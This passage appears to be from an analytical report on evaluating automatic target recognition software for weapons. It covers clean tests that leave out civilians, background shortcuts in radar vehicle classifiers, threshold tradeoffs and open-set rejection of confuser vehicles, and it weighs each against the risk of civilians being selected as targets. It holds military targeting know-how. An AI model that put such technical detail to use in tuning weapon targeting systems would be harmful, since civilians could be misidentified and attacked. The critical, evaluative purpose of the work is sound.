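Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested software that finds cars in the laser scans of self-driving vehicles. They asked whether its share of wrong detections stayed within a limit when conditions changed. One of their two datasets had 6,019 frames from 150 recordings of about 20 seconds each. Frames half a second apart show the same objects from nearly the same position. When Patel and Jung treated each frame as an independent trial, they reached a definite answer in 168 of 240 comparisons. That number fell to 5 when they counted each recording as one trial.

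The mix of vehicles in a test also needs to match the mix where the system will be used. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, notes that existing test cases often do not follow the distribution of conditions in actual use. Three thousand different family cars would be a large sample, but they would poorly represent the vehicles in a farming district. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug-safety specialists apply the rule of three to subgroups of patients, such as one age group. Weapons testers could do the same with kinds of vehicle. If a test of 3,000 civilian vehicles includes 30 tractors and the software makes no mistakes, its false-alarm rate on tractors could still be nearly 10%.

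### False alarms per square kilometre

The number of false alarms per square kilometre depends on what is in the landscape. Suppose software raises ten false alarms over 100 square kilometres of desert, or 0.1 per square kilometre, all on rocks and bushes. A town might have 2,000 civilian vehicles per square kilometre. If the software mistakes 1% of them for targets, it raises 20 false alarms per square kilometre, 200 times the desert rate. The desert rate cannot be scaled up to predict the town rate, because the desert test did not measure how often the software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a target.

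In U.S. Army tests of early target-recognition software, false-alarm rates depended heavily on the scene. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition Based Upon Sensory Inputs* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviewed a decade of research in which Army laboratories evaluated such software. The early systems had unacceptable false-alarm rates "in all but the most benign clutter", so a test confined to the most benign scenes would have missed the problem. This finding is still relevant to how systems should be tested, but it doesn't indicate current error rates because modern software is far better.

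Other units can also make false alarms look rare. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) describes a common measure that divides the total area of the false reports by the area of the image. Suppose the software reports one false target of nine pixels in every frame of 256 by 256 pixels. The false-alarm rate by this measure would be about 0.014%. The review also lists the number of false alarms per frame, which here would be one.

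### Where engineers set the threshold

The hypothetical figures below show how the choice of threshold affects the reports on the same 100 military and 10,000 civilian vehicles.

| Threshold | Military vehicles reported | Civilian vehicles reported | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 500 | 17% |
| Medium | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| High | 80 | 10 | 89% |

With the high threshold, the software misses 20 military vehicles instead of 5, but it reports 90 fewer civilian vehicles as targets. Commanders and lawmakers have to decide how many missed targets are acceptable in return for fewer false alarms, because the answer depends on what the missed targets could do and who is in the other vehicles. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes the same tradeoff for software that searches satellite images.

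A clean test has no civilian vehicles, so it can't record the software mistaking one for a target. Lowering the threshold can then only improve the score, because the software finds more targets. This gives a developer who tunes software on clean scenes an incentive to choose the low threshold, which in this example is the worst one for civilians. Clean testing can therefore make the software more dangerous as well as fail to measure the danger. Whether developers of fielded weapons have tuned them this way is not public.

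A threshold that works in one setting may fail in another. Patel and Jung chose a threshold in clear weather that kept the average share of wrong detections at about 9%. In rain, the same threshold produced an average of about 17%. The software's ability to separate right from wrong detections, measured by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve, had not declined. However, more of the candidate detections were wrong in the rain recordings, and they were distributed differently across the frames. There were only 24 rain recordings, and they also differed in location and traffic, so the comparison suggests but does not establish that rain was the cause.

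Raising the threshold does not always solve the problem. When Patel and Jung set a stricter limit of 1%, the thresholds that still met it under new conditions rejected more than 70% of the correct detections. According to *Definitions and Performance Measures*, software meant to work at an extremely low false-alarm rate needs changes to the algorithm itself.

### Missing civilians, unfamiliar surroundings and the wrong label

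Critics of clean tests often confuse three failures that have different remedies. One is that a test without civilians can't measure the false-alarm rate on civilians, though it may measure the detection rate accurately. Testers can fix this by adding enough civilian people and vehicles, of varied kinds, including some the software has never seen.

Software can miss military targets when the surroundings in use differ from those in training, even where there are no civilians. Other changes in conditions can have the same effect. In the radar studies that Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared, researchers trained software on images of three military vehicles taken at an angle of 17 degrees. Average accuracy on the same three types was 98% at 30 degrees and 76% at 45 degrees. Other researchers have measured losses after changing only the background. *Review of Automatic Target Recognition Evaluation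 Method Development* (He, Fu and Fu, 2023) describes test conditions as only a subset of the conditions in which a recogniser has to work. Testers who filled a desert car park with 3,000 civilian cars still wouldn't know how the software performs in a town.

Finally, the software's labels may not indicate whether an attack would be lawful. In a village with 10 fighters and 90 civilians, software whose only label for people is "person" could find all 100 and label nothing else as a person. Its detection rate and precision would both be 100%, but a weapon that treated every "person" as a target would select 90 civilians. Adding more villagers to the test would not expose the problem, since each would count as another correct detection. Testers would have to score the software on whether each person was a lawful target, which a camera may not show.

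The label mattered less for the older systems that shoot down missiles. An incoming missile is a lawful target because of what it is, so recognizing it correctly nearly settles whether it can lawfully be attacked. Correctly recognizing a pickup or a person settles much less. In a legal working paper on target selection, Sari (2026) expects autonomous targeting to spread to more kinds of targets and places.

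### The case for clean tests as a first stage

Clean tests are scientifically justified because they help isolate the cause of a failure. *Definitions and Performance Measures* distinguishes internal validity, meaning that no outside factor distorts the result, from external validity, meaning that the result carries over to real operations. To show that a condition causes a failure, testers have to show that the failure occurs when the condition is present and not when it is absent. Suppose software misses two tanks in heavy traffic. The cause could be the traffic, the distance, the haze or the camouflage paint. If the same software finds the same tanks at the same distance and in the same weather on an empty road, traffic is the likely cause. Without this clean run as a control, the engineers would not know what to repair.

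A clean test is also a cheap way to reject bad software. If a recogniser cannot find a tank in an open field, there is little point in paying for a test with hired drivers and a mock town. He and colleagues write that development normally runs from laboratory tests to field tests, and simple scenes belong near the start of that sequence.

For some weapons, a test without civilians fairly represents the intended use, and adding civilian vehicles would not improve the evaluation. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a research institute in Washington, gives the example of undersea warfare. It says that where civilians are absent and the targets are military vehicles, armed forces could probably use autonomous weapons lawfully in limited cases.

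This defence no longer holds when someone uses the first-stage result as evidence of how the system will perform around civilians. Testers isolate a cause by removing everything else from the scene, and what they remove may be what causes the software to make errors later.

Developers also cannot replace the later stage by combining the results of separate simple tests. One test may show that software finds tanks in a field, and another that it ignores cars in a car park. Neither test includes a tank half hidden behind a lorry, or a bus parked so close to a tank that the software reports the two as one object. These cases arise only when military and civilian vehicles share a scene, so testers have to include both in the same test.

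## Image experiments that change or remove the background

A recogniser that identifies a vehicle by its surroundings can still score well if the test images show the same ground as the training images. Researchers can expose this background shortcut by placing the vehicle in different surroundings, or by blacking it out and checking whether the software still identifies it.

Most of the published experiments use radar images, and the majority of those use MSTAR.

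### Early warnings about MSTAR

The MSTAR programme's planners knew that recognisers could fail outside familiar conditions. In *MSTAR extended operating conditions*, Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) pointed out that software which compares new images with stored examples is limited to the situations those examples cover. In 1998 Ross and colleagues described standard experiments for the public images, including several under extended operating conditions. According to Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf, the extended tests vary the viewing angle, the vehicle's configuration, the position of its movable parts and how much of it is hidden.

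All of these change the vehicle or the radar's view of it, and none moves the vehicle to a different landscape. The public images offered little chance to do so. Liu and colleagues note that the collection covers three grassland sites, but that most of the released images come from one of them.

Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) compared results on MSTAR with results on images from QinetiQ, a British defence company. The QinetiQ images had stronger background clutter, and the vehicles in them were not always centred. Together, Schumacher and Rosenbach (2004) and Schumacher and Schiller (2005) showed that several recognition methods scored well on MSTAR by using clutter that was identical in the training and test images, and warned against extrapolating the scores to real conditions. This account comes from Mousa Shaya's review of the earlier research in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition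 Is the Vehicle?*.

Researchers kept using MSTAR after the warning, but some began to crop the images more tightly around the vehicle. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that these researchers chose different crop sizes, so some crops still contained background and the results were hard to compare.

### Blacking out parts of the image

A radar image of a vehicle has three regions: the bright echoes from the vehicle, the dark shadow behind it where the beam does not reach, and the clutter around both. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, trained a neural network on complete MSTAR images of ten vehicle types. They then blacked out one or two regions in every test image and ran the same network again. Random guessing would classify about 10% of the images correctly.

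| Regions left visible | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow and clutter | 98% |
| Vehicle and clutter | 65% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% |
| Vehicle only | 34% |
| Clutter only | 23% |
| Shadow only | 16% |

On average, hiding the clutter reduced the network's accuracy almost as much as hiding the vehicle, but the results varied widely between vehicles. The network recognised the BTR-70, an armoured carrier, in every complete image, but in only 5% of images with the clutter hidden and 70% of images showing only clutter. By contrast, it recognised the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun in 99% of images showing only the vehicle and 4% of images with the vehicle hidden.

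The network correctly classified 97% of ZIL-131 truck images from clutter alone, the most extreme apparent shortcut. Belloni and colleagues suggest, however, that the network may have defaulted to "ZIL" whenever it was uncertain. It would then have labelled nearly every ZIL image correctly, whatever the image showed.

The fall from 98% to 33% probably overstates how much the network depended on clutter. Its training images never showed a vehicle surrounded by solid black, and a network can misclassify an unfamiliar image even if the useful information is still there. Heiligers and Huizing, in a 2018 study that Shaya also reviews, reached 97.2% by training a network on images cut to the vehicle's outline, so the vehicle alone contains enough information to separate the ten types. Belloni's network either had not learned to rely on that information alone or could not use it when the background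 was black.

Some of the information in the clutter region may also come from the vehicle. Radar waves can bounce between a vehicle and the ground before returning to the antenna, and these delayed echoes can appear outside the vehicle's outline. Belloni and colleagues give these echoes and the match between training and test backgrounds as possible reasons why clutter matters.

Geng and colleagues swapped the clutter in MSTAR test images, which is closer to moving the vehicle than blacking out part of the image is. According to Shaya's review, accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The images were still complete, so the loss is harder to attribute to black patches.

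### Dividing the credit between regions

In the table, the vehicle alone gives 34% accuracy and the clutter alone 23%, but the two together give 65%, more than their sum. In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) divided the credit for accuracy among the three regions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a payoff among players who cooperate.

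The method reveals the regions one at a time and credits each with the improvement that follows when it appears. The improvement depends on what is already visible, so the calculation averages over all six possible orders. If v is the score with the listed regions visible, and V, S and C stand for vehicle, shadow and clutter, the credit for clutter is

⅓ [v(C) − v(none)] + ⅙ [v(V,C) − v(V)] + ⅙ [v(S,C) − v(S)] + ⅓ [v(V,S,C) − v(V,S)].

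Belloni's accuracies can illustrate this, assuming that a completely black image would score 10%. The vehicle, shadow and clutter can be added to that image in six orders. Clutter adds 13 points when it comes first (two orders), 31 when it follows only the vehicle, 11 when it follows only the shadow, and 65 when it comes last (two orders), which averages 33 points across the six orders. The same calculation gives about 41.5 points for the vehicle and 13.5 for the shadow. The three averages add up to the full rise from 10% to 98%, and clutter's share of that rise is about 38%.

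Li and colleagues measured how much each image region contributed to the strength of the network's score for the correct vehicle type, rather than to its accuracy. They hid regions by replacing them with faint random noise instead of black. Across eight networks tested on MSTAR, clutter's share of the contribution ranged from 27% to 50%, and the vehicle's from 27% to 53%.

Of the eight networks, the one with the highest test accuracy, 98.2%, also relied most on clutter, which received 50% of the credit against 27% for the vehicle. In another network, the vehicle region counted against the correct answer for four of the ten vehicle types.

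Part of the cause was that the ratio between the average brightness of the vehicle and that of the ground around it differed between vehicle types but was similar in the training and test images of each type, so a network could use it to identify the vehicle. All the scenes were flat grassland, but the height, density and moisture of the vegetation can change how the ground reflects radar. When Li and colleagues adjusted the clutter to give every type a similar brightness ratio, clutter contributed a smaller share to the networks' classifications. The larger networks still used the texture of the ground, which the adjustment did not change.

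Studies disagree on whether networks trained on MSTAR depend on clutter. *Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) concluded that the network it examined used only information from the target. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the image regions most strongly associated with a network's answer. Heiligers and Huizing also used Grad-CAM, on a different network with 97.6% accuracy, and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten types.

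These findings can all be true if networks differ, as the spread among Li's eight networks suggests. Training matters too. Belloni and colleagues compared their main network with one trained without randomly shifting the images. The second network's accuracy on the complete images was less than three points lower, but it appeared to depend more on the background for some vehicles. A buyer therefore cannot assume that a recogniser uses a shortcut because others did, or that a high score rules one out.

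### Training on images without the vehicle

Shaya avoided the problem of unfamiliar black patches by using the same masking in training and testing. The main experiments used ConvNeXt-Small, a modern network already trained on ordinary photographs, and compared four kinds of input. One network received full images. Another received only the background, with a square around the vehicle set to zero. A third received only the square, with everything outside it set to zero. The last received only a map of which pixels the mask left visible.

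Shaya took several steps to keep the mask from revealing the vehicle's identity. The square was the same size for every image in an experiment, so it could not reveal how big the vehicle was. Shaya also adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, because a very bright vehicle could otherwise have left a trace in the background after its removal. Shaya used the map-only input to check whether a vehicle's position in the image could identify it, which mattered for the Chinese collection ATRNet-STAR, where vehicles are not always centred.

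Shaya trained each network three times from different random starting points and reported the average. The table gives the results under standard operating conditions.

| What the network sees | MSTAR, 10 types | ATRNet-STAR, 40 types |
|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 2.5% |

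The MSTAR background result comes from images of 128 by 128 pixels with the central 96 by 96 removed, leaving a frame 16 pixels wide. A smaller hole, 64 pixels across, gave almost the same accuracy, 74.9%. If the network had depended mainly on stray echoes close to the vehicle, accuracy should have been much lower with the larger hole. The standard deviation across the three runs was 1.3 points. A small network trained from scratch scored 61.8% on the same frame, and about 40% when the frame was only 8 pixels wide.

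The result for ATRNet-STAR is more surprising because its makers had criticised MSTAR for this flaw and recorded vehicles in five different scenes. A network given only images without vehicles still chose the correct type from 40 options 63.3% of the time, 25 times the rate of guessing. The vehicle's position explains little of this, since the map-only network scored 5.2%.

How the images were divided probably explains more. The standard split randomly assigns 70% of them to training and 30% to testing. Shaya notes that images of a vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so a random split is likely to put the same vehicle, parked in the same spot, in both sets. Recording in more places does not remove the shortcut if the test images come from the same places as the training images.

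Shaya's experiment shows how high a score a network can reach on MSTAR using only the background. It does not show that 73 of the 99 points came from the background, because the background-only network had nothing else to learn from, whereas a network that sees the full image may rely more on the vehicle. Belloni's experiment comes closer to measuring what one particular network had learned to use, despite its problems with black patches.

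The "vehicle only" results need similar caution. For ATRNet-STAR, the square was 80 pixels wide, while the median box around a vehicle was 45 by 45. For a vehicle of that size, more than two thirds of the square is still ground and shadow, so the surroundings may have contributed to the 87.3% result. The 97.2% that Heiligers and Huizing obtained on MSTAR with closely cut outlines is stronger evidence that the vehicle alone is enough.

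### Moving to a new scene

ATRNet-STAR also has an official test in which the landscape changes. The training images come from two simple scenes (sandstone and bare soil), and the test images come from three cluttered ones (a factory, a city and woodland). Shaya repeated the masking experiments on this test. The middle column below gives accuracy on held-out images from the training scenes.

| What the network sees | Training scenes | New scenes |
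|---|---|---|
| Full image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the mask only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

A developer who tested the network only on sandstone and bare soil would have reported nearly 97% accuracy, but in the new scenes it was wrong more than three times out of four. The official benchmark results for this test are similarly poor, with accuracies from 12.9% to 33.6% for networks that use the same kind of image.

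Hiding the background raised accuracy in the new scenes by 8 points. A network trained on full images combines clues from the whole image, and on sandstone the pattern of the ground often indicated the right vehicle. In a city those patterns are missing or appear beside a different vehicle, but the network still uses them, and they can outweigh correct clues from the vehicle. A network trained only on the central squares has learned fewer of these false clues. Accuracy improved in all three new scenes, though less in woodland (from 20.0% to 23.9%) than in the city (from 22.2% to 30.2%).

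The background shortcut is only part of the problem. Accuracy still fell from 94.7% to 30.8% for the network that saw only the central square. The ground left inside the square may account for some of that loss. The vehicles' own signatures also change when buildings or trees partly hide them. The training was also narrow, with 29 of the 40 vehicle types appearing only on sandstone, so a network trained in more places might do better.

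Every vehicle in ATRNet-STAR is civilian, and a typical error is to mistake one model of car for another, so these errors do not represent attacks on civilians. Each image is a small crop around a single vehicle, so the software never had to find the vehicle or decide that a scene contained no target. None of these experiments tested whether a recogniser that has learned to associate a certain field with tanks would report a tractor in that field as a tank, though it might well do so.

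The results are strong evidence against relying on a clean test to show that a system will still recognise its targets outside the test range, at least for radar images and for networks trained on a few simple scenes.

Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, also reports a steep loss of accuracy between MSTAR and "ATRNet-STAR", but that comparison is not usable as evidence. Milligan's "ATRNet-STAR" results include military types such as the T-72 and BMP-2, and the paper attributes the dataset to a 2020 report from the U.S. Air Force's research laboratory. The ATRNet-STAR dataset that Liu and colleagues published in 2025 has only civilian vehicles and comes from a Chinese university. Milligan also says that the same trained network produced both sets of results, yet the first set covers seven classes and the second covers ten, four of which are absent from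 the first. Milligan's general advice to use MSTAR for developing and debugging software, but not for judging whether the software is ready for operations, agrees with the better-documented experiments.

### A network trained on radar images

A network first trained on photographs may be badly prepared for radar, so Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a radar foundation model. Foundation models are trained on large, varied collections of data and can then be adapted to particular tasks. SARATR-X learned from about 180,000 radar images by filling in hidden parts of each one, and Shaya adapted it to the two vehicle collections before testing it.

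On full images, SARATR-X did about as well as ConvNeXt, scoring 99.1% on MSTAR and 91.3% on ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X scored higher than ConvNeXt in every run, with 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR. The full-image scores alone would not show that SARATR-X could get more information from the background.

SARATR-X also did poorly on the new scenes, scoring 16.8% on full images and 26.1% on the central squares. ConvNeXt's 6-point lead on the full images means little, because SARATR-X was 3 points ahead in the official benchmark. The ranking seems to depend on details of how researchers train the networks.

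Shaya suggests that filling in hidden parts of radar images may teach a network to represent terrain texture especially well, but did not test this. The comparison is evidence against assuming that more radar data will remove the shortcut. It does not show that radar foundation models in general make the shortcut worse, because it covers only one such model, trained in one way, and the images had to be enlarged to fit it.

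### Changing the viewing angle

The radar's depression angle, or how steeply it points down, increases as an aircraft approaches a vehicle. From a height of 1 kilometre, the angle is 15 degrees when the vehicle is 3.7 kilometres away along the ground, and 30 degrees when it is 1.7 kilometres away. The steeper angle shortens the vehicle's shadow and changes which surfaces produce the strongest echoes.

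Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images from one, two or three of the four available angles (15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees) and tested them on the rest. Every network received 230 training images for each vehicle type, so networks trained at more angles did not have more data. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

Shaya summarises this as a loss of 15 to 20 points for each 15 degrees, but the first step is steeper. Networks trained at a single angle averaged 87% on new images from that angle and 58% on images from 15 degrees away, a drop of 29 points. The average fell by about 19 and 13 points over the next two steps. Results also varied widely between angles. Networks scored 71% to 72% when moved between 30 and 45 degrees, while none scored above 42% at 60 degrees.

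Training on more angles did not help when the total number of images stayed the same. In tests at 45 degrees, a network trained only on images from 30 degrees scored 71.0%. Replacing some of those images with ones from 60 degrees gave 71.3%. Using images from 15 degrees instead lowered accuracy to 63.9%, because they replaced more useful ones. The result might be different with much more data at every angle, which Shaya did not test.

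The losses are much larger than in the older MSTAR studies, where networks trained at 17 degrees still averaged 98% at 30 degrees. But those tests had only three vehicle types, so guessing would have scored 33%, and the types differed from each other more than 40 models of car, van and truck do. The accuracy lost when the angle changes therefore depends on how similar the vehicles are. A network may still tell tanks from buses after a change that leaves it unable to reliably tell one van from another.

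An operator can tell when the viewing angle differs from those in the training images, because the aircraft's position gives the depression angle and the developer knows which angles the training images cover. Shaya proposes that software compare these angles and pass the image to a human analyst when the gap is large. There is no similar measure for a change of scene, such as from sandstone to a village.

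To show how much a model relies on the background, Shaya recommends reporting every accuracy figure beside the accuracy on the background alone and on the vehicle alone, which takes two extra training runs. A buyer could ask for the same figures. Developers have also tried to prevent this reliance by training on vehicles cut out of their surroundings or by swapping in other background clutter during training. It is less clear whether these methods work in a new scene, and Shaya leaves that comparison to later work.

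### Camera and infrared images

Networks can also use the background as a shortcut in ordinary photographs. Belloni and colleagues mention one that could tell wolves from huskies by the snow or grass around them. Masking experiments on military vehicles in camera or thermal images are hard to find. The radar percentages do not apply to these images, because a camera may show wheels, windows and markings that a radar does not, and a thermal image depends on the temperature of the vehicle and the ground.

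*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, tested a general model that links images with text on 289 cropped images of military vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. The model had no special training on these vehicles. Its accuracy varied between videos, at 81% on the first, 45% on the second and 88% on the third.

Alblas and colleagues link the difference to video quality. They did not mask the background or move the same vehicles to a new place, so the 45% figure is not evidence that the model relied on the background. Three videos are also a small sample, even if they supply many frames. The study still shows that an average over all 289 images would have hidden the fact that the model failed more often than it succeeded on one video.

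Its main purpose was to find such patterns of failure automatically. The method converts each image into a list of numbers representing its content, then subtracts the average for that type of vehicle, so the remainder mostly represents the surroundings. It groups similar images, and a second model generates a description of what each group has in common. Engineers can then see whether the errors are concentrated in, say, snow or woodland. On photographs of dogs, the method identified disturbances the researchers had added on purpose, such as artificial rain or blur. On military vehicles, it grouped images by their surroundings, but the descriptions of different groups overlapped, and the researchers do not consider it ready to replace human inspection.

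*YOLOatr* (2025) presents a recogniser for small objects against cluttered backgrounds in thermal images and reports better generalisation across changes in range, viewpoint, clutter and illumination. Users need better results in varied clutter, but these results do not show whether the software has learned to recognise the vehicles or just a larger set of backgrounds. To find out, an engineer would need to test it on the same vehicles in places that were not in its training data.

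## Experiments with vehicles and people outside the target list

Every test image in the radar masking experiments showed a type of vehicle that was in the network's training data. On a road outside a town, a recogniser will also pick up buses, tractors and delivery vans that its developers never included. How it classifies them depends on which labels it can assign and how well it can detect that an object is unfamiliar.

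### How a classifier labels a bus

Suppose engineers train a classifier on three types: tanks, armoured carriers and howitzers. For each image, it computes a raw score z for each type, then converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%:

share of type i = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃))

A bus might score 1 for tank, 3 for carrier and 0 for howitzer. The shares are 11%, 84% and 4%, so a closed-set classifier labels the bus an armoured carrier. The 84% means only that the bus resembles a carrier more than a tank or a howitzer, although it looks like a fairly confident identification. The formula uses only the differences between the scores, so scores of 11, 13 and 10 would give the same shares. An object that barely resembles any of the three types can therefore get the same result as one that strongly resembles all of them.

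The simplest kind of open-set recognition labels an object "unknown" if the highest share is below a threshold, such as 90%. The scores below are hypothetical.

| Object | Scores (tank, carrier, howitzer) | Highest share | Closed-set answer | Answer with a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armoured carrier | 2, 9, 1 | 99.9% | Carrier | Carrier |
| Bus | 1, 3, 0 | 84% | Carrier | Unknown |
| Delivery lorry | 1, 6, 0 | 99% | Carrier | Carrier |
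| Half-hidden tank | 4, 2, 1 | 84% | Tank | Unknown |

The threshold corrects the error on the bus but not the one on the lorry, and it makes the software miss a real tank. The bus and the half-hidden tank have the same highest share, so no threshold on that value can separate them.

The method assumes that unfamiliar objects get low shares. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey of the field, gives two reasons why this assumption can fail. The range of possible unknown objects is enormous, so a rule that works for some may not work for others. Some images, including ones designed to fool the software, also get high shares even though they show nothing the software was trained to recognize.

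*Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* (2022) adds a second check. After the software picks the closest known type, a separate yes-or-no classifier for that type checks whether the object belongs to it. The bus might look more like a carrier than like a tank, but the software would label it a carrier only if the carrier classifier also accepted it.

### Training a network to reject confusers

Flynn, with Ebersole and Zelnio of the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory, trained radar recognisers to respond weakly to vehicles outside the target list (*The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, 2025). Ten vehicle types were "mission targets", which the network had to name. Three more were confusers that the network saw in training, labelled only as non-targets. The team used the remaining types only in the test, to represent vehicles that nobody had anticipated.

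Just before its final layer, each network represents an image as a list of 128 numbers. The team measured the strength of this internal signal by the length of the list, F, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. During training, the network adjusts itself to reduce a penalty called the loss, which differs between targets and confusers:

- for a mission target: −log(share of the correct type) + λ × max(50 − F, 0)²
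- for a training confuser: −(average of the logs of all the shares) + λ × F²

The constant λ sets the weight of signal strength in the loss. A mission target with F = 30 adds a penalty of 400λ, which falls to zero once F reaches 50. A confuser with F = 30 adds 900λ, and its penalty reaches zero only when F does. Training therefore strengthens the signal for targets and weakens it for confusers.

The other part of the loss trains the network to name targets correctly and to give confusers equal shares for every type. If the bus in the three-type example were a training confuser, its shares of 11%, 84% and 4% would make this part of the loss 1.84. Shares of a third each would make it 1.10, the lowest possible.

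In the test, the software answers "unknown" if F is below a threshold and otherwise names the type with the highest score. The team chose the threshold that maximized the difference between the share of confusers rejected and the share of mission targets rejected by mistake. This rule gives the two error rates equal weight. Engineers need images of confusers to set the threshold, and the best threshold for those confusers may not suit other objects.

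The team also trained 25 networks on the same images, each from a different random starting point, and averaged their outputs and signal strengths. Networks that start differently tend to make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out in the average.

Because real radar images are expensive, most of the training images were simulated from three-dimensional models of the vehicles. The team added at most 250 real images, or about 19 for each of the 13 vehicle types in training, and tested only on real images.

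| | One network, no real images | One network, 250 real images | 25 networks, no real images | 25 networks, 250 real images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mission targets named correctly, without the threshold | 43% | 86% | 35% | 92% |
| Separation of targets from confusers (area under the curve) | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| All test images handled correctly, with the threshold | 41% | 71% | 32% | 74% |

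The middle row gives the probability that a randomly chosen mission target has a stronger signal than a randomly chosen confuser. Guessing would score 0.5, so 0.95 is a good result.

Averaging made the networks worse when they were trained only on simulated images, probably because they had all learned the same errors from the same simulations. Averaging cannot cancel an error that every network makes. The simulations came from SAMPLE, whose makers used detailed records of the real vehicles to match simulated and real images closely. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), such close matching is unlikely to be possible in actual operations. Even so, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) reports that the simulated images have plainer backgrounds than the real ones. Clean scenes can therefore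 be present in the training data as well as in the test.

The best system in the table mishandled about a quarter of the test images. Flynn and colleagues report that many confusers passed the threshold and were labeled as one of two mission targets, which the paper identifies only as classes 6 and 9. Adding a small network trained to combine the 25 outputs raised the overall score from 74% to 76%, probably because it handled another 10% of the confusers correctly. Both scores also count targets that the system rejected or misnamed, so they don't measure how often it left non-targets alone. A weapon's evaluation would have to report separately the share of confusers it accepts as targets.

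### What the confusers were

The paper refers to its vehicles by number, but the source of the images narrows down what they were. *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR* (Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, 2023) describes the extended collection as SAMPLE plus the rest of the public MSTAR images. Compared with SAMPLE's vehicle list, MSTAR's adds five types: the T-62 tank, the BTR-60 armoured carrier, the BRDM-2 scout car, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer. SAMPLE has ten types and the experiment had ten mission targets, so the confusers were probably among these additions, perhaps along with MSTAR's metal reference object.

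The experiment tested whether software rejects other vehicles from military collections. It included no cars, buses or people, and the truck and the bulldozer were the closest it came to civilian traffic.

The results may underestimate how well such software would do on a street. A T-62 looks much more like a T-72 than a bus does, so it should be harder to reject. But the network learned what to reject from only three types of confuser, and a weak signal from a scout car doesn't guarantee a weak signal from a bus, so testers would have to try the software on buses to find out.

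### A library with missing vehicles

Mousa Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* includes an experiment on gaps in a recogniser's library of example images. Of the 40 civilian vehicle types in ATRNet-STAR, 30 had 115 training images from one viewing angle and 115 from a second. The other 10 had 230 images from the first angle and none from the second. Shaya tested the networks at the second angle, then repeated the experiment with a different 10 types missing at that angle until all 40 had been left out.

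| Angle in the library → test angle | Accuracy when every type is missing at the test angle | Accuracy on the ten missing types when the other thirty are present | Images of the ten missing types that get the name of a library vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° → 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15° → 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15° → 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

With a gap of 45 degrees, the networks recognised the missing types 9.0% of the time, against 22.4% when every type was missing. In one group of ten, accuracy fell to 2.7%. The networks gave missing vehicles the name of a library vehicle 89.5% of the time. Random guessing would do so 75% of the time, which suggests that the networks were biased towards the wrong names. Shaya suggests that they used the appearance of the steep angle as a clue. Only the thirty library types had appeared at 60 degrees in training, so the networks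 tended to label any image that looked like 60 degrees as one of them. The background shortcut works in a similar way, with the ground as the clue.

Users could easily overlook the problem if they saw only the average accuracy. At 60 degrees, the same networks correctly named the thirty library types 68.6% of the time and the other ten types 9% of the time. If each type counts equally, the average over all 40 was about 54%.

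This is only an analogy for unknown civilians. The collection has no military vehicles, and the networks had 230 images of each "missing" type from another angle, so they could have given the right name. A closed-set recogniser trained only on military vehicles has no right name for a bus. Shaya describes the errors as confident identifications, but the results record only which name the networks chose, not how high it scored. The networks could not answer "unknown", and a score threshold might have caught some of the mistakes.

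The experiment suggests a risk for developers who add civilian vehicles to their training data unevenly. If they record tanks both on a test range and in a town, but buses only on the range, the software may learn to label vehicles in towns as tanks. None of these studies tested that case, but it has the same structure as Shaya's.

### Detectors that report only "vehicle"

Developers can also download general detection software that already recognises cars, buses and people in everyday photographs. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of such detectors on STORE, a new military dataset. The team, from research institutes and defence companies in several European countries, used 3,316 frames from 80 videos that consortium members had recorded at a military site in France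 and a test facility in Norway. The frames contain 5,414 labelled people and 5,269 labelled vehicles, including T-72 tanks, armoured carriers, howitzers, and civilian cars and vans. Trees or rain partly hide some of them, and some scenes are snowy.

This is closer to a mixed scene than most public collections, but the scoring did not distinguish military from civilian. Ready-made detectors usually have no category for tanks, so the team merged all vehicles into one class, "vehicle", and all people into another, "person".

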